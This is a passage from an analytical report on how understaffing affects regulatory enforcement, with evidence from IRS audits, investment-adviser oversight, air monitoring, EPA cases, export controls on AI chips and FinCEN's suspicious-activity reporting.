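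The drop had other causes besides departures. Managers in the division for small businesses and self-employed people started no new audits from March 2025 to the end of September because they didn't know what resources they would have. Partnership audits had already fallen by 66 per cent in fiscal 2024, while the IRS was hiring rapidly. TIGTA attributes the decline to a reorganisation, staff transfers and training delays, as well as the later cuts.

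Headcount also understates the loss. According to Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities*, TIGTA considers current staffing "consistent with historical" levels but adds that the cuts happened quickly and that many experienced employees left. Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* reports that about a third of revenue agents, who audit financial records, had left by January 2026. New recruits who replace them will complete fewer audits for some time.

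The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2024) expected the IRS to respond to budget cuts by giving up its least profitable enforcement first, and therefore calculated that a small cut would lose less revenue per dollar than a large one. The IRS had less choice in 2025, because many people left through retirement or a deferred resignation programme. Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *IRS staffing cuts will reduce revenues, driving deficits higher* cites research in which each dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners brought in more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. Yet the IRS started 27 per cent fewer audits of people with incomes above $400,000, so it did little to protect its most profitable work.

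The IRS shifted towards audits that need less staff time. In fiscal 2025, it proposed $19.1 billion in additional tax after field audits, which need the most staff time, down from $24.1 billion two years earlier. The amount it proposed after audits by mail rose that year from $6 billion to $7.7 billion.

### Notices that need few staff

Collection revenue held up largely because the IRS resumed its automated notices in February 2024, having paused several kinds during and after the pandemic. Revenue from these notices rose by nearly 12 per cent that fiscal year. According to *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025* (Bramwell, 2026), the IRS sent about 3.2 million notices to individual non-filers in fiscal 2025, after sending none in fiscal 2023.

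The Automated Collection System, the phone and letter operation, appeared to collect 88 per cent more per employee, but TIGTA warns against taking this figure at face value. The calculation divides a full year's revenue by the number of staff left at the end of the year, and the restarted notices had brought in extra money.

An earlier pause gives some idea of what happens without notices. TIGTA's *Federal Employee and Retiree Trends Show Increased Tax Noncompliance* reports that the tax debts of current and retired federal employees grew by 32 per cent, or more than $1.5 billion, between fiscal 2021 and 2024. Financial Planning's *Tax noncompliance growing among federal employees, retirees* adds that the number of people in arrears rose by 43 per cent, although the total number of employees and retirees fell slightly. TIGTA partly blames the suspension of collection programmes. However,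 suspending collection leaves old debts unpaid even if nobody becomes less willing to pay, and the pandemic may have made it harder for some people to pay on time.

Automated notices work best when the IRS already knows that someone owes money or hasn't filed. More than three-quarters of the tax gap comes from returns that understate the tax due. Record-matching software can find some of the understated tax, but an auditor has to look for the rest. An agency could therefore lose half its auditors and still collect well from people who admit what they owe.

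### Record receipts

Taxpayers paid a record $5.3 trillion in fiscal 2025, 4.2 per cent more than the year before. Receipts depend on both how much tax people owe and the share they pay, so the increase does not show that compliance held up. Compliance was steady if the amount owed also grew by 4.2 per cent, but if it grew by 8 per cent, the share paid fell, for example from 85 to 82 per cent. Receipts from individual income tax rose by $232 billion that year while receipts from business income tax fell by $79 billion, but incomes, profits and tax rules all affect these totals, so they do not show how compliance changed in either group.

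The revenue also arrived too early to show much effect from the cuts. Individual returns for 2024 were due in April 2025, while the cuts were still under way, and employers had withheld tax from wages throughout the year. Audits take years to finish, so most of the revenue from audits the IRS didn't start in 2025 would have come in later years. TIGTA expects the consequences to become "more apparent over time".

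Taxpayers may also be slow to change their behaviour. If Americans overestimate the risk of an audit as much as the Uruguayan business owners did, they may not notice a 30 per cent drop for years. But the IRS cuts were national news, so taxpayers were more likely to hear about them than to notice an unpublicised fall in the audit rate.

The Treasury responded to the poor 2025 figures by noting that enforcement collections rose 12 per cent in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to Particle News' *IRS Enforcement Slumps After 2025 Cuts as Early 2026 Shows Rebound*. Some of that money may come from audits and collection cases that began before the cuts. Enforcement revenue is also an ambiguous measure of compliance, because the IRS has more to collect when more people fail to pay on time.

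The Budget Lab at Yale estimated that cutting 22,000 IRS staff could reduce revenue by $1.9 trillion over ten years through lower compliance, the Peterson Foundation reports. That averages $190 billion a year, about twice what all IRS enforcement now brings in, so most of the loss would have to come from people who start paying less but would never have been audited anyway. At today's level of receipts, the annual loss would be about three percentage points of the tax owed, similar to the drop from 85 to 82 per cent in the example above. A loss of this size is possible, but it depends on how strongly taxpayers respond, which the figures for 2025 do not show. New random audits of returns filed after the cuts would provide a much better test.

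### Investment advisers under a new regulator

A change in financial regulation gives better evidence, because researchers could compare firms that moved to a new regulator with similar firms that didn't. In *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019) studied American investment advisory firms. Until 2012, the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversaw those managing more than $25 million. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, gave the SEC many private funds, such as hedge funds, to oversee. To free up staff for them, the law transferred advisers managing between $25 million and $100 million to state regulators.

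The advisers' legal duties stayed the same, including the duty to put clients' interests first. Together the states gained thousands of firms, but most governors didn't increase the regulators' budgets. The firms' registration fees went to the state governments, which were short of money at the time. The state regulators were therefore in nearly the same position as an agency whose covered firms multiply while its staff doesn't.

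Charoenwong and colleagues tracked client complaints from 2009 to 2014. They compared 2,089 transferred firms with 4,683 that stayed with the SEC and managed less than $1 billion. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group's complaint rate from the change in the other's. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the recovery from the financial crisis.

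In an average year, about 1.07 per cent of individual advisers received a complaint. After the transfer, the rate for advisers at the transferred firms rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, or 30 to 40 per cent of the average. This relative increase occurred while complaint rates across the whole sample fell from 1.69 per cent in 2009 to 0.68 per cent in 2014. Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar put the increase at 60 per cent in a 2017 draft, *Investment Adviser Regulatory Jurisdiction and Reported Misconduct*, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

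The two groups had similar trends before 2012, which makes the comparison more credible. The result also held when the comparison group consisted only of mid-sized firms in New York and Wyoming, which stayed with the SEC because Wyoming had no regulatory scheme for advisers and New York didn't examine them. Relative to their average rates, complaints alleging at least $100,000 in damages rose by 55 per cent, and complaints alleging a breach of the duty to clients rose by about 30 per cent. Complaints of outright fraud did not clearly increase. Charoenwong and colleagues infer that advisers mostly became less careful of their clients' interests.

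### Was it the staffing?

The transfer changed more than the number of staff per firm. In *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"*, which addresses an earlier version of the paper, Reuter (2018) points out that regulators can differ in resources, information, specialisation, and how often they detect misconduct or mistakenly find it. If state officials helped clients recognise bad advice, complaints could rise even as advisers behaved better.

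The differences between states make that explanation less likely. Complaints rose less where the regulator had more staff per firm. Staffing was measured in 1999 so that the transfer couldn't have affected it. The estimates imply no increase in a state with about 0.4 staff per firm, compared with an average of roughly 0.1. States in the top quarter for budget growth also saw little increase. If effective regulators had been encouraging complaints, the best-resourced states should have seen the largest rise.

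Advisers more than 50 miles from the state regulator accounted for most of the increase, although this estimate is fairly imprecise. Firms with mostly less wealthy clients accounted for nearly all of the increase. These clients were probably less likely to know about the transfer and start watching their advisers more closely. State regulators also appeared less likely than the SEC to act after a client complained, but the evidence is borderline.

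SEC oversight of the comparison firms may have changed too. The agency had fewer advisers to examine but many new private funds, so it could have become either stricter or more lenient with the advisers it kept. Charoenwong and colleagues therefore call the size of the gap only suggestive. States with more staff may also differ in ways the data don't capture. Even so, this is unusually direct evidence that thinner oversight makes firms behave worse, and because clients made the complaints, it doesn't depend on regulators finding the violations. Complaints may understate the problem for rules that protect people who can't tell when a firm has harmed them.

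### Cleaner air on monitored days

Some American air monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a published schedule. Using daily satellite data, Zou (2021) found in *Unwatched Pollution* that air quality in the monitored areas was significantly worse on the other five days. The gap came from temporary reductions in pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and the city risked breaking the federal standard.

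Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which Zou takes as a sign that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. A city that breaches the standard can face tighter controls, so both it and its factories benefit from low readings. The largest gaps tended to be in places with a lot of wood-product manufacturing or mining, according to a summary by the American Economic Association.

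Very little besides the monitoring changes on a six-day cycle. Factories and traffic follow the seven-day week, and monitoring every sixth day covers each day of the week equally often. The law, the staff and the plants are the same on monitored and unmonitored days, which makes this comparison cleaner than one between years or regulators. However, satellites measure the air over an area and cannot show which plant cut its emissions.

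Zou's result concerns predictability more than staffing. Checking on one day in six is high coverage by most standards, but if firms know the date, the agency learns little about how they behave on the other five. An understaffed agency that visits on a regular rotation could have the same problem, and its records would then overstate compliance.

*Informed Enforcement* examines a case in the opposite direction, the introduction of real-time air monitors in China, using the central government's criteria for which places received them. With the monitors, officials took more action against local firms and targeted it better, and total pollution fell. The monitors may have worked partly by exposing officials to the central government, which could now see the results of lax enforcement.

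### One fine, many plants

The value of an inspection or fine also depends on how many other firms hear about it. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, estimated that in the year after a fine for water pollution in the United States, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds. The effect on other plants was almost as strong as on the fined plant. They attribute this to the regulator's reputation, since other plants see a fine as evidence that the regulator is serious.

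If that is right, enforcement can keep up with growth better than the coverage rate suggests. Suppose a state has 100 plants, 10 of which would violate the rules. A fine that cuts violations by two-thirds prevents about seven. If the state has 200 plants and 20 would-be violators, the same fine prevents about 13, at no extra cost to the agency.

Fining one plant deters the additional plants only if they keep track of what the regulator does. They probably do if they get their permits from the same state office and their industry has a trade press. A firm that doesn't know the rule applies to it has no reason to pay attention to another firm's fine. Deterrence might also weaken if fines became so rare relative to the number of firms that managers saw each one as bad luck.

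The main difficulty with the estimate is that regulators don't hand out fines at random. They may fine a plant after an unusually bad year, when the next year would probably be better even without a fine. A state that starts issuing fines may also be getting tougher in other ways. Shimshack and Ward compare fines with other kinds of monitoring and enforcement. This comparison helps to separate their effects, but it cannot rule out a general change in attitude that managers noticed and that doesn't appear in the data. And because the violation figures come mostly from the plants themselves, a fine might make some plants cleaner and others more careful about what they report.

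### More EPA cases, fewer inspections

EPA's recent figures show a shift away from the kind of enforcement that Shimshack and Ward studied. The numbers below come from EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) and cover only federal activity.

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | 7,802 | 8,611 | 8,296 |
| Checks made without a visit | 5,522 | 4,012 | 5,724 |
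| Orders to comply | 758 | 707 | 971 |
| Administrative penalty orders | 956 | 1,084 | 1,107 |
| Civil court cases concluded | 78 | 60 | 49 |

In fiscal 2025 EPA concluded 2,127 civil cases, 276 more than the year before and the most in nine years. Nearly all of the increase was in orders to comply. Civil court cases, which EPA tends to use for the most serious violations, were at their lowest in at least ten years.

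A single reporting duty may account for the whole rise. Under rules revised in 2021, public water systems must submit inventories of the pipes that connect buildings to the water main, so that officials can find those made of lead. EPA concluded more than 300 cases about these inventories in fiscal 2025. It doesn't state how many it concluded the year before, so it's uncertain how much they added to the increase. But an agency can raise its case count quickly by pursuing missing paperwork.

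Critics focus on penalties. EDGI, a research group that monitors federal environmental data, calculated that 71 per cent of the cases EPA both began and settled in the first year of Trump's second term carried no penalty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* also finds lighter penalties in administrative cases, and a 36 per cent drop in inspections for toxic substances. These findings don't prove that deterrence fell. An order without a fine may be a sensible response to a late inventory, like the Norwegian warnings. But if a plant that saves money by polluting is ordered to stop without a fine, it keeps the profit it made before it was caught.

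The case counts also mix two administrations, because fiscal 2025 began in October 2024, almost four months before Trump took office. *Trump EPA touts enforcement, ex-staffers credit Biden* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that former officials credited the results to the previous administration. Inside Climate News found that three-quarters of the 61 criminal cases that courts decided in that fiscal year had begun before Trump's second term. One case, against the truck maker Hino Motors, accounted for 69 per cent of all civil penalties, and the government had announced it five days before the inauguration. As with IRS audits, a change in the number of cases an agency opens can take years to affect the number it closes.

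EPA's preliminary figures for the administration's first year, which run to January 2026, show more than 2,300 concluded civil cases and nearly 12,000 monitoring activities, which include inspections and off-site checks (EPA, 2026). The monitoring total for fiscal 2025 was 14,020. Both periods include late January to September 2025, so the difference means that EPA carried out about 2,000 fewer checks from October 2025 to January 2026 than in the same months a year earlier. The federal government was shut down for about six weeks of that period, which could explain much of the drop, and officials may still add late entries.

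## Export control records

EPA knows where its permitted plants are because each had to apply before it could discharge anything. Under American export controls, a company that wants to sell abroad first decides for itself, without any official seeing the decision, whether its product is on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology with military as well as civilian uses. If it is, the company checks whether the destination and buyer require a licence. Ordinary commercial goods generally need one only when they are going to an embargoed country, a banned buyer or a banned use. A company that misclassifies its product can ship for years without appearing in the licensing files of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

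An exporter that is unsure how to classify a product can ask the Bureau to do it. GAO counted 5,577 such requests in fiscal 2013 and 3,700 in 2023. Exporters may know the list better now, or more of them may be classifying products without asking. An exporter that discovers it has broken the rules can make a voluntary self-disclosure.

The Bureau tests exporters' paperwork against the facts mainly through end-use checks. Before granting a licence, officials may check whether the foreign buyer is genuine and the deal makes sense. After shipment, they may verify that the buyer has the goods and is using them as the licence allows. They can also check goods shipped without a licence under an exception. Export control officers posted abroad make these checks, and agents based in the United States travel to places that no officer covers. If officials cannot confirm that a buyer is legitimate,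 the Bureau can add it to a public Unverified List.

### Checks, applications and staff

Exporters of these goods don't register with the Bureau, so it has no list of covered firms from which to calculate a coverage rate. Licence applications are the nearest substitute. The table uses GAO's counts. The right-hand column shows staff figures for fiscal 2024 because GAO gives no exact figures for 2023.

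| | Fiscal 2013 | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 |
| End-use checks | 1,033 | 1,509 |
| End-use checks per 100 applications | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Enforcement positions | 171 | 247 |
| Licensing and rule-writing positions | 217 | 218 |
| Applications per licensing and rule-writing position | 114 | 174 |

By this measure, coverage hardly fell. Enforcement positions grew almost as fast as applications, and checks per position stayed at about six. The following year, officials made slightly fewer checks, just over 1,440 in 60 countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*.

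This measure makes enforcement look better than it is, however, because firms that evade the rules don't apply for licences. It can even improve when enforcement gets harder. Suppose officials make 1,600 checks against 40,000 applications, or 4 per 100. If the government then bans a trade that used to produce 10,000 applications, honest exporters stop applying and the rate rises to 5.3 per 100, even though agents have a new kind of smuggling to look for. The rate also doesn't measure the quality of the checks. In an earlier review of firearms exports, GAO found that staffing gaps, limited training and insufficient data were hampering the Bureau's checks.

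On the licensing side, the workload per position rose by about half. The same staff also write rules and investigate whether imports threaten national security, and the president uses those investigations as a basis for tariffs. Kessler (2026), who heads the Bureau, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that it had started more than a dozen of them. The law firm Miller & Chevalier reports in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) that licence processing slowed over the same period, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

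### Cases per agent

The Bureau's 2026 request lists an average load of 26 cases and 19 leads per enforcement agent, though a later page lists 23 cases without explanation. According to the request, agents who do similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations typically handle 6 to 10.

At 23 cases each, about 150 investigators would have about 3,450 cases. In the last fiscal year before the request, the Bureau brought nearly 70 administrative enforcement actions. Of these, 42 denied export privileges to people and companies that courts had already convicted, leaving fewer than 30 for everything else. Prosecutors take some cases to criminal court, and agents close others with a warning letter or after finding nothing wrong, so the 3,450 are not all proven violations awaiting punishment. But the gap between cases and actions is wide enough to make enforcement swamping plausible,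 since an agent with 23 cases must leave most of them alone at any given time.

The request was for 193 more agents, to bring the average down to between 6 and 10 cases per agent. Dividing 3,450 cases among 343 agents gives just over 10. That excludes the leads, which would number about 2,850, and new agents would presumably find more cases.

All these figures come from the Bureau, which was asking for money. GAO asked how it had calculated the number of positions in its annual requests and received no documentation or analysis. The Bureau also produced a workload assessment in 2024 but didn't give GAO the model behind it. Its last bureau-wide workforce plan dates from 2016. The Bureau may well need the agents, but outsiders cannot check how many it needs because its statistics count tasks without recording how long each takes.

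### What Congress has funded

| Fiscal year | Bureau's request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $303 million | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | No full-year budget by early December 2026 |

The Bureau had $191 million in fiscal 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025) reports that a Senate committee first proposed $211 million for 2026. The final figure was $235 million, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The president signed that budget on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026).

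The Bureau had asked to add 226 enforcement positions to the 247 it had in fiscal 2024. By July 2026 it had added 52, for a total of 299. Kessler then asked for 669, and for an increase in enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. The previous year's request listed 12 officers overseas, so that number had apparently already doubled, unless the two documents cover different jobs.

This time Congress seems more willing to pay. The House bill includes the full $450 million (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*), and the committee approved it by 32 votes to 28 in May (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). A Senate draft from November has $414 million (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of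 Commerce and Justice, Science*, 2026). In the meantime the government is running on a stopgap law that lasts until 11 December (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026).

Short-term funding has limits as a remedy for understaffing. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Congress gave the Bureau an extra $22 million, which it used to create 57 temporary positions. The Bureau later moved the staff in 56 of them into permanent posts that were already vacant. This kept the new staff but didn't increase the authorised size of the workforce, even though the controls on Russia are still in force.

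### How the rules came to cover more

From fiscal 2013 to mid-2026, enforcement positions grew by 75 per cent. Neither the Bureau nor GAO has published a comparable figure for covered firms, but the rules have repeatedly brought in more of them.

The government can expand export controls by adding buyers to the Entity List, which identifies foreign companies and people it considers a security risk. Exporters generally need a licence to supply them. Officials added 185 names in fiscal 2013 and 465 in fiscal 2023. Every exporter has to screen its customers against the longer list.

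Other rules cover buyers by description. In October 2022 the government restricted exports of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chip-making equipment, and it extended those controls a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, sellers of advanced AI chips have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. Sellers must therefore find out who owns their customers. In September 2025 the Bureau extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. Within two months, during trade talks with China, it suspended this rule until 10 November 2026.

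American rules can also reach goods made abroad with American technology. The German manufacturer Bosch supplied the Chinese company Huawei with sensors and software that needed American licences under a rule introduced in 2020. According to the Bureau's settlement, Bosch's small team for American export controls "did not have sufficient expertise or resources" to deal with the new rule. Bosch was a large company with lawyers and a compliance team, but it did not realise what was required when the rule first covered it. Smaller firms must be more likely to make this mistake.

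Frequent rule changes make compliance harder. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. In May the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but kept it in the regulations for another eighteen months. Exporters asked whether the older requirement for Chinese-owned companies still applied, and in 2026 the Bureau had to issue guidance confirming that it did. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that officials are also talking to industry less while they stress enforcement. If many violations come from misunderstanding, advice might prevent more of them than an investigation would, and take less of an agent's time.

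Relaxing a ban can also create work. In January 2026 the Bureau began reviewing applications to export some advanced chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and a requirement that the buyer screen its own customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. To enforce these conditions, officials have to check sales volumes and another company's customer screening, whereas under an outright ban they only have to look for the chips themselves.

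### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, these controls applied mostly to the physical chips, so a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could rent time on one in a data centre elsewhere. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports suspicions that a data-centre company in Singapore sold this kind of access.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or companies with parents there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as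 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The threshold measures hardware capacity, whereas a compute threshold measures the computation used to train a model.

Linked data centres count as one. The duty continues after the sale, so an operator that bought its chips lawfully may need a licence if it later gives Chinese customers access above the threshold. Data centres that already gave such access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Sales to American-owned buyers are exempt, but their suppliers must report the transactions.

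The covered firms now include data-centre operators that may never have exported anything. An official making an end-use check can count the servers in a building, but needs customer contracts, ownership records and some measure of how much computing each customer receives to learn who is using them remotely from another country. The official also learns little from a visit about customers who sign up later. The Bureau's staff will therefore need more time for each check while the number of places to check increases.

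The word "knowledge" also makes enforcement harder, because investigators have to establish what a company knew and when. That takes longer than noticing that a form is missing. A supplier can't escape the rule by ignoring obvious warnings. In a 2025 case, the Bureau argued that Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, had "reason to know" that its customer was a Chinese military university under another name.

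According to the Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Neither will have to find the agents to enforce the duties it creates.

### Larger penalties

The Bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Kessler describes the increase as a break from a time when companies treated export violations as a cost of doing business.

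The starting year makes the increase look larger than it was. The Bureau's 2026 request lists a $300 million penalty against the disk-drive maker Seagate in April 2023, which nearly matches the total for all of 2025. In 2017, civil and criminal penalties against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE came to $1.19 billion. Annual totals swing with one or two huge settlements, so they are a poor guide to whether the typical violator faces a greater risk. Cadence's $95 million administrative penalty, for example, makes up a large part of the 2025 figure.

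The law also limits how far fines can make up for rare detection. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for unlicensed shipments. This was the legal maximum, twice the value of the transactions. Suppose a company could make a $2 million profit on an illegal sale worth $10 million. The largest fine would be $20 million, so a company that cared only about average losses would go ahead unless it saw at least a 10 per cent chance of paying. Once fines reach the cap, the Bureau can raise the expected penalty further only by catching more violators. (Prison and the loss of export privileges add to the deterrent, perhaps more than the fine does.)

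The large settlements were with Applied Materials, Bosch and Cadence, established companies that can pay and want to keep trading. Miller & Chevalier mention front companies in other recent cases, and a company with few assets has little to lose from a fine of any size. The two groups also differ in what they did. Applied Materials misjudged whether equipment assembled in South Korea needed a licence because its compliance staff applied a legal test that doesn't appear in the export rules.

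Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told a House subcommittee that new agents would more than pay for themselves in fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*. The department wanted nearly $152 million for 290 agents and 23 support staff. Its 2026 request credits each agent with an average of $3.3 million in penalties a year since 2012. Yet civil penalties and criminal fines in the latest year the request covers came to about $11.5 million, or about $77,000 per investigator. Whether the agents would pay for themselves depends on how often the agency wins a penalty as large as ZTE's. Raising money from fines is also an odd goal for this agency, because fines would fall if enforcement worked well enough to prevent violations. An agency that had to fund itself through fines would do better to pursue solvent companies that made mistakes than resellers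 that deliberately sent chips to China.

### Self-disclosure

Higher penalties could help indirectly by persuading companies to disclose violations, provided that they see a real risk of being caught. A firm gains from confessing only when the reduced fine is below the expected penalty for silence. Bosch disclosed its violations and paid about $36 million. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, citing the disclosure and Bosch's cooperation. Cadence pleaded guilty and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. A compliance officer comparing the two cases might well recommend disclosure, although the violations differed, so the comparison cannot show how much disclosure saved Bosch.

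The natural test is whether disclosures rose after 2024, but Kessler gives no number for them and GAO's table of the Bureau's workload doesn't include them. The closest figure is the law firm's count of settlements in one small area, the rules on foreign boycotts. Under these rules, American companies must report requests to join boycotts that the US government opposes, and the Bureau penalises companies that take part or fail to report. The Bureau published one such settlement in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, and all four involved voluntary self-disclosures.

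None of the four settlements began with detection, though four cases are too few to establish a trend. Companies in this area may usually confess, or those that keep quiet may rarely be caught. If the second explanation is right, the companies that confess must have a motive other than fear of being caught, such as a new owner's wish to clear up old problems. The violations dated from 2019 to 2024, so some had gone undisclosed or unresolved for years.

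Even a full yearly count of disclosures would not show why the number changed. A rise could mean that companies fear detection more, or that new rules created more violations to disclose. The Bureau could help narrow this down by publishing how many disclosures were serious and how many concerned violations its agents already had a lead on. Users of EPA's Audit Policy disclosed mostly minor violations. Bosch's case was not minor, but it may not be typical, since large settlements get publicity that trivial ones do not.

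### How many AI chips are diverted?

The government can count licensed sales exactly, so Lutnick could tell senators that Nvidia had not yet sold any of its H200 chips to China. Official records of diverted chips include only what investigators have found. Kessler's main example of diversion is an indictment of three people over an alleged scheme to divert several billion dollars' worth of servers containing advanced chips through Southeast Asia.

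If prosecutors prove that case, its value would be a minimum for the whole trade. Estimating the total requires knowing what share of diversion investigators detect. For example, if they have found diverted servers worth $2 billion, the total would be $4 billion if they detect half of diversion by value and $20 billion if they detect a tenth. The Bureau's records provide no basis for choosing between those shares. Converting dollars into a number of chips adds further error, because a server's price covers much more than its chips and varies by model and buyer.

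An analyst can also compare the chips that manufacturers shipped to a country with the capacity of its known data centres. This method doesn't depend on what agents happened to find, but chips that are unaccounted for may be in storage, in transit or in a data centre that nobody has publicised. The November rule also complicates comparisons over time. A chip in Singapore that serves a Chinese customer would count towards an estimate of Chinese access to American computing but not towards an estimate of smuggled hardware, because the chip has not moved.

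The Bureau could get a better figure from the checks it already makes. If it checked the location of 200 randomly chosen shipments of advanced chips and found chips missing from 10, the loss rate would probably be between 3 and 9 per cent. This would use about a seventh of a year's end-use checks, and agents would have to give up visits to buyers they already suspect. The sample would still miss chips that exporters shipped under a false description.

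## Financial reporting records

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, gets too many reports for its staff, whereas export-control officials get none from the smugglers they most want to find. FinCEN, which had 259 staff, received nearly 29 million reports from banks, casinos, money transmitters and other businesses in fiscal 2025, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*.

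Most of these reports are currency transaction reports or suspicious activity reports. A bank files a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, so filing one takes no judgement. It files a suspicious activity report when it suspects that a customer's transaction, typically of $5,000 or more, involves money laundering or another crime. Both are third-party reporting, and the bank itself breaks the law if it fails to file.

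### More reports, fewer staff

The table combines the budget document's staff figures with the filing counts in FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

| | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports | 4.3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 4.8 million |
| Currency transaction reports | 20.6 million | 20.9 million | 20.5 million | 21.5 million |
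| FinCEN staff (full-time equivalents) | 286 | 274 | 271 | 259 |
| Suspicious activity reports per employee | 15,000 | 16,800 | 17,300 | 18,500 |

FinCEN would need about 220 full-time staff to spend five minutes on each suspicious activity report. Its headcount had fallen to 244 by November 2025, according to AML Intelligence's *Number of FinCEN staff cut by 11% over last year* (2026). The budget allowed for 273 in fiscal 2026, and FinCEN has asked for 314 in 2027.

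The ratio is a better measure of the pressure on FinCEN than of how many reports go unread, because 464 federal, state and local agencies can also search the reports. Other regulators conduct most bank examinations.

Banks now do much of the checking themselves. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, found that 19 member banks employed more than 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering compliance. In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts from their software and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts.

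Cash reports have multiplied partly because the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) puts the 2023 equivalent at about $72,880. Inflation therefore broadens the reporting requirement slightly every year, without Congress voting on the change or anyone estimating the cost of the extra work.

### How many reports does anyone use?

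GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4 per cent of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Some agencies also download the data into their own systems. During 2023, agencies opened less than 3 per cent of the decade's cash reports through both routes combined.

There is no official figure for how often law enforcement uses suspicious activity reports. GAO found that FinCEN receives little data from law enforcement on its use of the reports, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*. The usual substitute comes from the Bank Policy Institute's survey, in which a median of 4 per cent of these reports led an investigator to contact the bank. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) gave the same percentage in a letter, where it complained of "tens of millions of unused reports".

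That 4 per cent probably understates use of the reports. An investigator can learn from a report without contacting the bank, and the figure covers only the surveyed banks that kept such records. But opening a report doesn't prove that it helped.

A low rate of use would also be tolerable if nobody could tell in advance which reports would matter. Adjusting the cash threshold for inflation would have eliminated at least 90 per cent of cash reports each year since 2014. A higher threshold would reduce suspicious activity reports less, since their number depends more on what worries a bank. For an earlier GAO report, FinCEN estimated that doubling both thresholds would have cut banks' cash reports by 65 per cent in 2018 and their suspicious activity reports by 21 per cent. FinCEN's director said in July that the Treasury was discussing the thresholds (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed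 by lawmakers of both parties*).

### The "crying wolf" model

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, showed how a government can get more reports and learn less from them. In the model, a bank handles a transfer that may be laundering. The bank can pay to have the transfer checked, which gives it an imperfect signal, and can then pay again to file a report. Investigators see only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious it was. If they prove laundering that the bank didn't report, the bank pays a fine, but there is no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

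Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90 per cent of the time. The bank will then find 180 transfers suspicious, of which 90 are laundering. The other 820 will look clean, but 10 of them are laundering. Suppose also that investigators do best to investigate each transfer with a probability equal to its chance of being laundering.

With a moderate fine, the bank reports only the 180 suspicious transfers. Investigators look into half of these and about 1.2 per cent of the rest, 100 investigations in all, and catch about 45 launderers.

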